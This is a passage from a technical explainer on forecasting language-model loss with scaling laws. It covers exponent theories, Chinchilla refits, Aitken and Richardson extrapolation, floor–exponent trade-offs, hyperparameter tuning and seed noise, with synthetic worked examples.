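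The prediction that the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions, worked well for small networks trained on artificial problems with known d. For GPT-type language models, the measured exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This is consistent with their theory, since 4/d is strictly a lower bound on the exponent, but a bound that far from the measured value cannot supply the exponent that Richardson's method needs. An exponent near 1/3, as in later fits with a loss floor, would make the mismatch worse, because it corresponds to only 12 dimensions.

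*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) obtains the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as context grows. With n tokens of context, this uncertainty approaches its limit as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which the paper describes as n^(−β). This β differs from the β in the Chinchilla law.

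The derivation asks how far back a model can learn to look. In a sample of D tokens, random error in a measured correlation is about D^(−1/2). A correlation across n tokens is therefore detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2), which limits the useful context to

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use all the context within distance n*, its remaining excess loss comes from the more distant context it cannot yet use. This excess loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), so it falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). The theory has no free parameters to fit to the losses.

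Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on increasing amounts of each text, and the held-out losses fell at rates compatible with the predictions. They also plotted the loss separately for each context length and rescaled the curves with γ and β, after which the curves approximately overlapped. This overlap is less likely to happen by chance than a match in a single slope.

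Scale is the main limitation. The useful context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. The correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that. The prediction uses the short-range exponent, so even if the theory is right, the loss exponent could change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts.

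Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages. Early in training, the model's predictions are fairly flat and the exponent depends on the data; later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent approaches 1/3. If so, a forecaster who measured the exponent too early would get the wrong value.

### Fitted values and the Chinchilla replication

The best-known exponents come from the original Chinchilla fit, which gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same formula to 240 of the recovered losses and obtained 0.348 and 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02. Only the change in the token exponent is larger than the noise.

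The replication is more credible because it identified the error in the original fit. The original team had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, and one of the team's lead researchers confirmed this. The published paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The new fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter for compute-optimal training, compared with about 70 from the original fit. DeepMind used about 20 for Chinchilla, as its two other methods had recommended.

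Each pair of exponents α and β gives a compute exponent a through 1/a = 1/α + 1/β. For Liu and Gore's Chinchilla fit, the parameter exponent in the table comes from the fit's width and depth exponents.

| Runs and fit | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 |
| Chinchilla, Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.178 |
| Chinchilla, Liu and Gore, free exponents | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.159 |
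| Farseer, Liu and Gore, free exponents | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.161 |
| Farseer, Videau and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.127 |
| SK-Grid, Videau and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.162 |
| Fixed-exponent hypothesis | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.167 |

Most of these values are close to one sixth. If the errors in the replication's two estimates are independent, its compute exponent has a standard error of about 0.007 and is about 1.6 standard errors from one sixth. The exception is the fit by Videau and colleagues to Farseer, the same grid that gave Liu and Gore 0.161. Videau and colleagues kept the high-loss runs and held back the largest runs for testing, while Liu and Gore excluded the high-loss runs and included the largest ones in their fit.

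The implied compute exponent depends on the formula as well as the data. When Videau and colleagues added a coupling between N and D, the exponent fell to about 0.07 on Farseer and 0.10 on SK-Grid, Meta's own set of runs, and the fitted floor fell too. A value near one sixth therefore comes partly from assuming that the two penalties add.

### What a wrong exponent does to the forecast

The next table shows the results of applying the two-run formula to the last two runs of the synthetic example, at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs, with each of the Chinchilla exponents and with the true exponent of one sixth.

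| Assumed exponent | Floor | Forecast at 10^22 | Forecast at 10^24 | Forecast at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154, original fit | 1.745 | 2.174 | 1.956 | 1.849 |
| 1/6, true value | 1.800 | 2.179 | 1.976 | 1.882 |
| 0.178, replication | 1.843 | 2.184 | 1.993 | 1.909 |

The smaller exponent gives the lower forecast because both calculations start from the same measured drop of 0.26 nats. With a smaller exponent, the reducible loss shrinks more slowly, so that drop was a smaller share of it and more of it remains.

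The two Chinchilla exponents give forecasts 0.060 nats apart at 10^26 FLOPs. Under the example's true formula, the loss reaches 1.909 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs and 1.849 at about 2 × 10^27, so the gap equals a more than 100-fold difference in compute. An error of 0.01 in the exponent moves the forecast by about 0.025 nats, nearly three times the standard deviation from seed noise. To keep that shift below the noise, the forecaster would have to know the exponent to within about 0.004, which is slightly more than half the replication's standard error.

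The usual remedies for noise do not correct a wrong exponent. Repeating the runs only makes the measured drop more precise. Spacing the runs a factor of 100 apart instead of 10 nearly halves the noise but widens the gap between the two forecasts from 0.060 to 0.076 nats.

Data-dependent exponents could have a larger effect. Combining the TinyStories value of 0.185 with a parameter exponent of 1/3 gives a compute exponent of 0.119 and a forecast of 1.740, which is below the example's true floor. No one has shown that 0.185 applies to a frontier dataset, but the result indicates how much the forecast depends on which theory is right.

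### Evidence that would decide between the theories

Fitting existing runs more closely is unlikely to settle the exponents. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for all the versions of the Chinchilla formula that fit a set of runs almost equally well. In a synthetic case, two versions within 1% of the best fit gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 75, at 300 times the training range. On four real sets of runs, the estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146 among versions that fit at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. A good fit with exponents near 1/3 therefore doesn't rule out other exponents.

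A more direct test would change only the text. Researchers could measure γ and β for several texts, then train the same series of models once through each. Liu and Gore's account predicts that the exponents will match and only the coefficients will differ, while Cagnetta and colleagues' predicts that the exponents will follow γ/(2β). The texts would have to differ more than TinyStories and WikiText, whose predicted exponents are only about 1.6 standard errors apart. The training recipe would also have to stay fixed, because Videau and colleagues warn that learning rates and batch sizes can change the apparent shape of the loss surface.

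Cagnetta and colleagues studied the case where data alone limits the loss, while the 1/3 law concerns training time. A developer who may reuse D tokens can always choose a single pass, so the best loss with reuse cannot be higher than the loss from one pass. If the best loss with reuse fell toward the floor as D^(−0.185) and the one-pass loss as D^(−1/3), the single pass would eventually have the lower loss. At least one law must therefore stop holding at some scale on any text where both appear. Liu and Gore's suggestion about early and late training implies that the data-dependent law stops first. Larger versions of Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments could check this, and they should include runs that reuse their text.

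Other tests could target the mechanisms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes checking whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies. A correct prediction would be stronger evidence than another exponent close to 1.

For forecasting, the most useful test is to fix the exponents in advance, fit only the coefficients to small runs and predict the loss of a much larger run. With a smaller jump in compute, noise can hide the difference between candidate exponents. In the synthetic example, exponents of 0.154 and 0.178 give forecasts that differ by only 0.010 nats at ten times the compute of the larger pilot, where the combined noise in the forecast and the new run is about 0.006 nats. At a thousand times the compute, the forecasts differ by 0.037 nats and the noise is about 0.008 nats.

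## Estimating the exponent and the loss floor from small runs

If the exponent is not known from theory, a developer must estimate it from the same small runs used for the forecast. This takes at least three runs, because L(C) = E + K·C^(−a) has three unknowns. Estimating the exponent also makes the forecast much noisier. In the synthetic example, the noise amplification at 10^26 FLOPs rises from 3.4 with two runs and a known exponent to almost 12 with three runs and an unknown exponent.

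### Aitken's formula

In 1926 the mathematician Alexander Aitken published a method for finding the limit of a sequence whose error shrinks by the same factor at every step. According to Jbilou, it gives the exact limit s of any sequence of the form s + c·λ^n. The user does not need to know c or λ.

A power law has this form if the runs are equally spaced in log compute. If each run uses r times the compute of the one before, the reducible loss is multiplied by r^(−a) at each step, so λ = r^(−a). Runs at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs meet this condition, but runs at 1, 2 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs don't.

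Call the losses L1, L2 and L3, from the smallest run to the largest, and the two drops between them d1 = L1 − L2 and d2 = L2 − L3. The floor cancels in both drops, and d2 is smaller than d1 by the factor r^(−a). Therefore

a = ln(d1/d2)/ln r

Richardson's two-run formula puts the largest run's reducible loss at d2/(r^a − 1). Replacing r^a with d1/d2 gives Aitken's formula:

E = L3 − d2²/(d1 − d2)

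Aitken's method is Richardson's method with the exponent estimated from the runs instead of known in advance. For a target with s times the compute of the largest run, the forecast loss is E + (L3 − E)·s^(−a), where E is the estimated loss floor, L3 is the loss of the largest run, and a is the estimated exponent.

The synthetic losses of 3.0000, 2.6176 and 2.3570 fall by 0.3824 and then 0.2606. These drops give an exponent of 0.167, a floor of 1.800 and a forecast of 1.882 at 10^26 FLOPs, all correct. If the third loss is 0.005 too high, which is less than two standard deviations of the seed noise used earlier, the exponent becomes 0.175, the floor 1.847 and the forecast 1.916. That error moves the forecast by 0.034 nats, compared with 0.014 in the two-run formula with a known exponent.

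| Loss raised by 0.005 | Exponent | Floor | Forecast at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 1.800 | 1.882 |
| Run at 10^19 | 0.172 | 1.822 | 1.896 |
| Run at 10^20 | 0.153 | 1.727 | 1.835 |
| Run at 10^21 | 0.175 | 1.847 | 1.916 |

The middle run has the largest effect because we now use it to estimate how quickly the drops in loss shrink. It had little effect when the exponent was known.

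For small errors, the forecast changes by 2.8 times the error in the smallest run, −8.8 times the error in the middle run and 7.0 times the error in the largest. The noise amplification is therefore 11.6 for the forecast, and it is 17.3 for the floor. With a seed noise of 0.0027 nats, the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.031 nats. Under the example's formula, a loss 0.031 nats above the target's corresponds to a seventh of the target's compute, and a loss 0.031 nats below it corresponds to 18 times the target's compute. The estimated exponent has a standard deviation of 0.009, about twice the tolerable error from the earlier calculation.

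Jbilou warns that the formula becomes unstable when d1 − d2 is close to zero, and suggests averaging the data or not extrapolating in that case. Closely spaced runs have this problem. If the three runs are a factor of two apart and end at 10^21 FLOPs, d1 − d2 is 0.008, with seed noise of 0.0066. About one time in ten, the noise would make d1 − d2 negative and put the estimated floor above all the measured losses.

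Spacing the runs more widely reduces the amplification of the forecast, from 11.6 to 3.7 with runs at 10^17, 10^19 and 10^21 FLOPs. However, a compute-optimal run at 10^17 FLOPs has only about 29 million parameters, and models of that size are hard to tune well.

### The trade-off between floor and exponent

In the example, the errors in the estimated floor and exponent have a correlation of 0.99. If the estimated floor is too high, less of each measured loss is counted as reducible, so the observed drops are a larger share of the reducible loss and the fit requires a larger exponent. The two errors almost cancel over the range of the small runs.

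In the next table, we fix the floor at several values and, for each one, choose the exponent so that the curve passes through the synthetic losses at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOPs. The third column gives the curve's error at the middle run.

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Error at 10^20 | Forecast at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | +0.042 | 1.290 |
| 1.70 | 0.148 | +0.007 | 1.819 |
| 1.75 | 0.157 | +0.004 | 1.850 |
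| 1.80 | 0.167 | 0 | 1.882 |
| 1.85 | 0.178 | −0.004 | 1.915 |
| 1.90 | 0.191 | −0.009 | 1.951 |

Loss floors of 1.75 and 1.85 both fit the middle run to within 0.004 nats, but their forecasts differ by 0.065 nats. A developer would need several repeated runs to tell the two floors apart.

The fit in the first row omits the floor. Its exponent is less than a third of the true one, and its forecast is half a nat below the true floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, the January 2026 paper that warned of more than twofold errors in the exponent, gives a milder example. For six Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, omitting the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and increased the fit's mean squared error almost tenfold.

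The same paper explains why plotting L − E on a log-log chart does not solve the problem. The reducible loss should follow a straight line, but only if the estimate of E is very accurate, and the usual way to estimate E is to fit the whole curve. An error of 0.047 in the floor, as in the Aitken example, is 8% of the reducible loss at 10^21 FLOPs and 57% at 10^26.

The trade-off also appears in fits to real runs. Czech and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to 217 of the original Chinchilla runs in several ways, which differed only in how they measured the error. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the same law to 240 of the runs. Evaluating each published fit along its own compute-optimal path gives the following:

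| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | Floor | Compute exponent | Loss at 10^21 | Loss at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 1.817 | 0.178 | 2.304 | 1.880 |
| Czech and colleagues, outliers downweighted | 1.827 | 0.181 | 2.305 | 1.886 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error in log loss | 1.893 | 0.196 | 2.310 | 1.936 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error in loss | 1.905 | 0.199 | 2.312 | 1.946 |

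The estimated floor and exponent rise together. The four curves come from almost the same data and agree to within 0.008 nats at 10^21 FLOPs, near the top of the fitted range, but they differ by 0.067 nats at 10^26. Seed noise does not cause that difference, so the statistical error of any one fit would not reveal it.

### Checking the observed order

Engineers who simulate fluid flow face a similar problem. Theory gives the order of their numerical method, but boundary conditions, shocks or an uneven grid can lower it in practice. They therefore measure an "observed order" from three grids, using the same ratio of successive differences as Aitken's method. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial hosted by NASA, gives an example for the pressure recovered in a supersonic inlet. Three grids, each twice as fine as the last, gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The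 observed order is 1.79, compared with a theoretical order of 2, and the extrapolated value is 0.97130.

The tutorial then turns the remaining error into an uncertainty band with the grid convergence index, devised by the engineer Patrick Roache:

index = F·|relative change between the two finest grids|/(r^p − 1)

Here p is the order and r is the ratio of grid spacings. F is a safety factor, set at 3 for two grids and 1.25 for three or more. In the example, the index is 0.10% for the two finest grids.

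Roache (2004), in *Incremental Costs and Benefits of Calculation Verification*, argues that a third grid is well worth the extra computation because the engineer then verifies the convergence rate instead of assuming it. In a three-dimensional simulation over time, grids with 90 and 80 cells in each direction take 0.66 and 0.41 times as much computation as one with 100, so adding the 80-cell grid to the other two increases the total by about 25%. The third grid also permits a smaller safety factor, which shrinks an error band of 12% to 5%.

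Three results always determine three unknowns exactly, even if the formula is wrong, so three grids can verify the order only when theory provides a value to compare it with. NPARC Alliance includes a further test that compares the indices for the two pairs of grids and should give a ratio near 1; its example gives 1.002. But when the order comes from the same three grids, this ratio always equals the finest result divided by the next finest. A ratio near 1 therefore shows that those two results are close together, but it doesn't test the order.

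Roache suggests testing the estimated order with a fourth grid, by calculating the order from each of the four possible triples. If the results approach their limit steadily and the orders agree reasonably well with theory, Roache considers the numerical accuracy settled. Loss forecasters have no agreed theoretical value, but they can at least check whether the observed exponent stays the same from one triple to the next.

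When the synthetic loss with its second error term is measured at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs, the three smallest runs give an exponent of 0.179 and the three largest give 0.175. The true leading exponent is 0.167. The difference of 0.004 between the two estimates correctly indicates that one term is not enough, but seed noise gives that difference a standard deviation of 0.014. A developer would have to average more than 50 seeds at each scale for the difference to reach two standard deviations. Comparing the estimates can detect a serious failure of the power law, but it would usually miss an error of this size.

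The grid spacing that engineers prefer does not suit loss forecasts either. Roache recommends grids that differ by as little as 10%, which works because a simulation has little random error. Near 10^21 FLOPs, training runs 10% apart in compute would differ in loss by 0.009 nats. The exponent is determined by the difference between successive drops in loss, which would be about a twentieth of the seed noise. The index is also of little use here. For the three original synthetic runs, it gives an error band of 30% of the loss, because almost a quarter of the largest run's loss is still reducible.

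### Hyperparameter tuning

Small runs can have a larger error than seed noise when a developer chooses poor hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. A scaling law describes the best loss at each scale, so a badly tuned run lies above the curve. *Small-Scale Experiments*, released in August 2026 and revised in October, argues that such errors explain why many researchers have found scaling laws unreliable below about 100 million parameters.

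The researchers trained Llama-style models on educational web text and measured held-out loss in bits per character. They fitted the Chinchilla law to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions about the method, and kept models with 268 million parameters for the final test. These counts exclude embedding parameters. Since data grew in proportion to parameters, the test models each used about 10^19 FLOPs, 64 times the compute of the largest models in the fit.

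At each size they drew random configurations of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, its warm-up period, weight decay, two optimizer settings and one setting for how the model represents a token's position. They tried between 826 and 934 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest. They then repeated the fit as if they had tried fewer configurations.

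| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too much scatter for a reliable fit |
| 64 | A clear law, but poor extrapolation |
| 256 | An accurate law |

They judged every forecast against the best losses from the full search. With the full search, the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character. At four to five characters per token, that is 0.012 to 0.016 nats per token, several times the seed noise in the example.

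Other choices mattered less. All six ways of counting parameters gave a reasonable law. Forcing the parameter and token exponents to be equal slightly improved the test forecasts but made the validation forecasts worse. Choosing the best configuration separately for each combination of model size and token count halved the squared error on the test models.

Small models need more hyperparameter searching because a smaller share of their configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The estimated effective number of hyperparameters, γ, also fell toward 1 as models grew. γ is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss near its best value.

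This number determines how quickly random search improves. If the loss rises quadratically away from the best settings and there is no seed noise, the expected gap between the best of M runs and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Reaching the gap that a hundred runs achieve when γ = 2 would require about 14 runs when γ = 1 and about 860 when γ = 3. Seed noise invalidates this calculation. It also means that the lowest loss from a large search is partly luck and may be slightly below what the same settings would normally achieve.

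The 256-configuration requirement applies to a very broad search, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1. A developer who starts from good settings, or has reliable rules for adjusting them with scale, should need fewer. The search also takes little compute at these sizes. By the paper's accounting, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

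Poor tuning distorts the forecast most when its effect varies irregularly between scales. Suppose it raises the three synthetic losses by 0.020, 0.010 and 0.005 nats, from the smallest run to the largest. Aitken's forecast at 10^26 FLOPs rises by only 0.003 nats, because an error that shrinks steadily with scale closely resembles part of the power law. If poor tuning raises only the smallest run's loss, by 0.020 nats, the forecast rises by 0.051 nats. Using the same tuning procedure at every scale may therefore matter more than finding the best settings at one of them.

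### Unstable floors in real runs

Estimates of the loss floor were unreliable even with good tuning. The paper repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it because their estimated floors varied widely. The paper concludes that floor estimates are not trustworthy until the loss begins to level off, which it had not done at these sizes.

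The unstable floors affected a comparison of two transformer architectures. Both use normalization layers to keep the numbers passing through the network in a stable range, but pre-norm places them before each main block and post-norm places them after. Pre-norm had the better scaling curve over the sizes tested. When each architecture had its own fitted floor, the curves implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at larger scales, but when both shared one floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The researchers favored pre-norm because it did better near the tested sizes and was easier to tune, and the field had already reached the same conclusion.

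The paper's Appendix D derives how an error at one scale affects the forecast. The forecast comes from a straight line fitted to log loss against log scale, so the weights follow the earlier least-squares formula, with log scale in place of C^(−a). An error in the log loss at one scale changes the forecast log loss by that error times the scale's weight. For four scales equally spaced on a log axis and a target one step beyond the largest, the weights from smallest scale to largest are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. For a target five steps beyond, they are −1.7, −0.4, 0.9 and 2.2. Errors at the ends of the range therefore matter most, and their effect grows as the target moves further away.

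The derivation divides a fixed compute budget among the scales using these weights, the compute each run needs, and the benefits of further tuning. In its example, a run at each scale uses four times as much compute as a run at the next smaller scale. The largest scale gets about 20% fewer runs than the next largest but 3.2 times as much compute. The second-smallest scale, whose weight is zero, gets a single run. The researchers have not yet tested this plan in practice.

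A straight line on a log-log plot requires a known floor, as the appendix acknowledges. It suggests that fits with an unknown floor can behave quite similarly, but the synthetic example gives a very different result:

| Known in advance | Estimated from three runs | Amplification at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | Floor and K | 1.8 |
| Floor | Exponent and K | 0.5 |
| Neither | Floor, exponent and K | 11.6 |

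With a known floor, the forecast is less noisy than the measured losses, because little reducible loss remains at the target and an error in estimating it has little effect. Most of the difficulty comes from estimating the floor and the exponent together. Doing so also changes the best way to divide the compute budget among the runs. The middle run has the largest weight in Aitken's forecast, so saving compute on the middle scales would weaken the fit where it is most sensitive.

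### Fixed-compute sweeps

A forecast along the compute-optimal path also requires developers to find that path. In a common method, the second of three in the original Chinchilla paper, they train models of several sizes at each compute budget. They plot loss against the log of model size, fit a parabola and use its lowest point as the estimate of the best size for that budget. They then fit a straight line to the best sizes and budgets on a log-log plot and extend it to estimate the best size for a larger budget. Czech and colleagues (March 2026) found that this method gives wrong answers even with noise-free data.

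Under the Chinchilla law, the loss rises at different rates on the two sides of the optimum unless α equals β, so a symmetric parabola fitted to it has its lowest point in the wrong place. The shift depends on the two exponents and on how the developer spaces the model sizes, but not on the compute budget. Every estimate of the best size is therefore wrong by the same factor, which changes the height of the line but not its slope.

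With the original Chinchilla exponents, the error in the predicted number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs is 0.3% when model sizes range from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1% when they range from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. If one exponent is three times the other, the same two ranges give errors of 1.7% and 23%.

Developers also have to guess the optimum to center the sweep. The slope is still correct if the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, but if the guess gets steadily worse as budgets grow, the slope is wrong too and the error increases the further the fit is extrapolated. In simulations that combined unequal exponents with off-center sweeps, the error in the token estimate reached 35%. The published sweeps for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek all appear to have off-center points, but Czech and colleagues could not determine the size of the resulting errors from the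 charts alone.

They estimated the cost of using the parabola method for Llama 3, whose largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. Using data points recovered from Meta's chart, they compared the method with a direct fit of the whole Chinchilla law. The parabola method gave an optimum with about 60% more tokens than the direct fit, and correspondingly fewer parameters. By their estimate, this wasted 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). Removing off-center points and sweeps with little curvature brought the two methods into close agreement.

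Errors from the parabola fits affect the predicted loss much less than the training plan. In the synthetic example, losing 6.5% of the compute at that scale raises the loss by about 0.001 nats, which is less than the seed noise. The loss changes slowly near the optimum, so a developer can choose a noticeably wrong model size and still get almost the best loss.

The parabola's minimum value, which estimates the optimal loss at each budget, is also slightly wrong. When both exponents are 1/3 and the sweep runs from 1/16 to 16 times the optimum, the parabola understates the reducible loss by about 0.3%. This error is the same fraction at every budget, so it changes K but not the floor or the exponent. If the sweep's center drifted relative to the optimum from one budget to the next, the fraction would vary and the floor and exponent could be wrong too.

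As an alternative, Czech and colleagues recommend fitting all five constants of the Chinchilla law directly. Many developers avoid this because the fitting programs can stop at a wrong answer. The loss is far more sensitive to the exponents than to A and B, by a factor of about 3.5 × 10^11 in one test case. Their method searches over the exponents alone, which reduces that factor to 11.

On noise-free data, the method recovered all five constants almost perfectly. In 9,216 simulated fits with noise and off-center sweeps, its worst error in the exponent for optimal model size was 34%, compared with 44% for the standard direct fit and 716% for the parabolas. The parabolas have no bias when the sweeps are centered and the exponents are equal, but even then their estimates had about eight times the variance of a direct fit. The trade-off between floor and exponent remains. The four fits to the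 Chinchilla runs in the earlier table were all direct fits.

### Seeds and checkpoints

The seed noise of 0.0027 nats is a favorable assumption. It comes from five repeats of one small model under one recipe, and real fits usually have larger errors. Czech and colleagues chose noise levels of 0.01 to 0.05 for some of their simulations to match the scatter around the fitted curves in six real experiments. That scatter includes the effects of imperfect tuning and any failure of the formula, as well as seed noise. With errors of 0.01, a forecast from three runs using Aitken's formula would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 nats, more than the reducible loss left at 10^26 FLOPs.

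*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025), the widest survey, found still larger variation: changing only the random seed can alter the loss by up to 4%. The survey collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and estimated over a thousand scaling laws. At a loss of 2.36 nats, 4% is 0.09 nats, or 35 times the noise in the example. This is an upper limit across many kinds of model, so the standard deviation for one controlled recipe can still be much smaller.

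They also give 4% as the best forecasting error that scaling laws typically achieve, and consider it good enough for comparing many design choices. It would be of little use for a frontier forecast, because 4% of the predicted loss of 1.882 is 0.075 nats, and only 0.082 nats of reducible loss remain at that point.

One unlucky run can distort a fit, so Choshen and colleagues recommend training at least five models, even if they are small. Larger models generally gave better forecasts, but adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse. Refitting with each model left out in turn did not reliably identify the bad run. The researchers suggest using extra compute to train models of different sizes instead of repeating one size with new seeds, because new sizes average out the noise and add information about the curve.

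One advantage of repeats is that they measure the noise directly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses Delphi, a series of open models with three seeds at every compute budget below 10^23 FLOPs. Averaging three seeds would reduce the noise in the synthetic forecast from 0.031 to 0.018 nats.

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, provide more data without additional training runs. Choshen and colleagues found that fitting the Chinchilla law to losses from throughout training gave much better forecasts than using only the final losses. Losses from the very beginning of training were an exception. For some model families, including Pythia and Meta's OPT, excluding the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

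A checkpoint saved partway through a run usually has a higher loss than a finished run of the same length, because developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which reduces the loss. To correct for this, *Small-Scale Experiments* saves eight checkpoints from each run and trains each for another 25% of its steps while the learning rate falls almost to zero. The extra training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the 268-million-parameter models by 98%. This method produces finished models at eight token counts for about 2.1 times the compute of the main run, compared with about 5.6 times for eight separate runs.

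All eight results share one seed and one set of hyperparameters, so their errors are likely to be correlated. They help show how loss depends on the number of tokens, but they can't replace independent runs at different model sizes.

Another option is to borrow part of the formula from a different family of models. Choshen and colleagues fixed A and α at published values and estimated the other constants from checkpoints of a single model. For the OLMo family, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one with an error below 1%. For OPT, predictions of the 175-billion-parameter model's loss from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters were off by 37%, 25% and 15%, respectively. Borrowing an exponent avoids much of the noise from estimating it, but the forecast depends on whether the two families share it.

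## Several error terms, and whether the loss is a sum of powers

The forecasts so far have treated the reducible loss as one power of compute, or as the sum of two. Richardson's method requires the error to have a definite leading term and the remainder to shrink faster than that term. Theory guarantees this for neural networks only in special cases, and recent fits suggest that a language model's loss is not a simple sum of powers.

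### A rate is not an expansion

For a single elimination, the condition is

L(C) = E + K·C^(−a) + R(C), where R(C)/C^(−a) goes to zero as C grows

and K is a constant. With runs at C and rC, the two-run formula then gives the floor plus an error of

(r^a·R(rC) − R(C))/(r^a − 1)

The size of the remainder R therefore limits the accuracy of the estimate. To cancel several error terms, the forecaster needs R to be smaller than the last term cancelled.

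A convergence rate is a weaker statement than an error expansion. It is usually only an upper bound on the reducible loss, a constant times C^(−a), so the coefficient can still vary with C. Suppose the reducible loss in the synthetic example is 1% above the formula at 10^20 FLOPs and 1% below it at 10^21. The rate is unchanged, but the forecast at 10^26 falls by 0.031 nats, more than three times its standard deviation from seed noise. Sharma and Kaplan's exponent of 4/d has this weakness because, strictly, it is only a lower bound on how fast the loss falls.

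*On the Effectiveness of Richardson Extrapolation in Machine Learning* (Bach, 2020) shows how much the distinction matters. It extrapolates the parameters that a training algorithm produces, not the losses of models of different sizes, but the algebra is the same. If the parameters after k steps are x_k and their error is proportional to 1/k, then 2x_k − x_(k/2) cancels the error.

The method works best on averaged gradient descent. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters downhill at each step, and the averaged version reports the mean of all positions so far, which makes it robust to noise. The drawback is that the poor early positions stay in the mean. For smooth convex problems with a well-defined minimum, Bach proves that the mean after k steps is

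x* + Δ/k + a remainder that shrinks exponentially

where x* is the optimum and Δ is a fixed vector. Richardson's combination removes Δ/k and leaves only the exponential remainder. It also has a simple interpretation, because twice the mean of all k positions minus the mean of the first half is the mean of the second half.

For example, suppose the distance to the optimum starts at 1 and each step removes 10% of what remains. The mean of the first 50 positions is 0.199 from the optimum, and the mean of the first 100 is 0.100 from it. Twice the second mean minus the first is only 0.001 away. If the gradients are noisy, the improvement stops at the noise level.

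The same step does not improve accelerated gradient descent, which uses momentum. Its loss approaches the minimum as 1/k², the same rate as for averaged gradient descent, but its parameters oscillate around the optimum instead of approaching it from one direction. For example, if the original error is cos(ωk)/k, the combination has error (2/k)·(cos(ωk) − cos(ωk/2)), which still shrinks only as 1/k and can be four times the original bound.

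Bach found mixed results for a third algorithm, Frank-Wolfe, which moves toward one corner of the allowed region at a time. With a step size of 1/k, extrapolation improved the convergence of the loss from 1/k to 1/k². With a step size of 2/(k+1), the loss already converged as 1/k² and extrapolation did not help. A second elimination would not help in either case, because the remaining error zigzags.

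### When theory guarantees whole powers

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguish two kinds of scaling. In the variance-limited regime, one resource stays fixed while the other grows, and the loss approaches a finite limit. For a fixed network and a dataset of growing size D, random sampling perturbs the training objective with a variance proportional to 1/D. If training responds smoothly, the average loss differs from its limit by an amount proportional to 1/D. A similar argument gives a difference proportional to 1/width for a very wide network on a fixed dataset.

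In this regime, if the limit exists and the loss is smooth around it, the error expands in whole powers (1/D, 1/D² and so on), whatever the data or architecture. The exponents in Richardson's method would then be known, as they are for the trapezoid rule. Bahri and colleagues observed exponents close to 1 across several architectures and image datasets, though they did not prove the result for small-batch training.

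In the resolution-limited regime, one resource is effectively infinite and the other determines how finely the model can divide the data. The exponent is usually between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. Changing the input images or adding noise to them changed the exponent considerably, while merging the image classes into broader ones did not.

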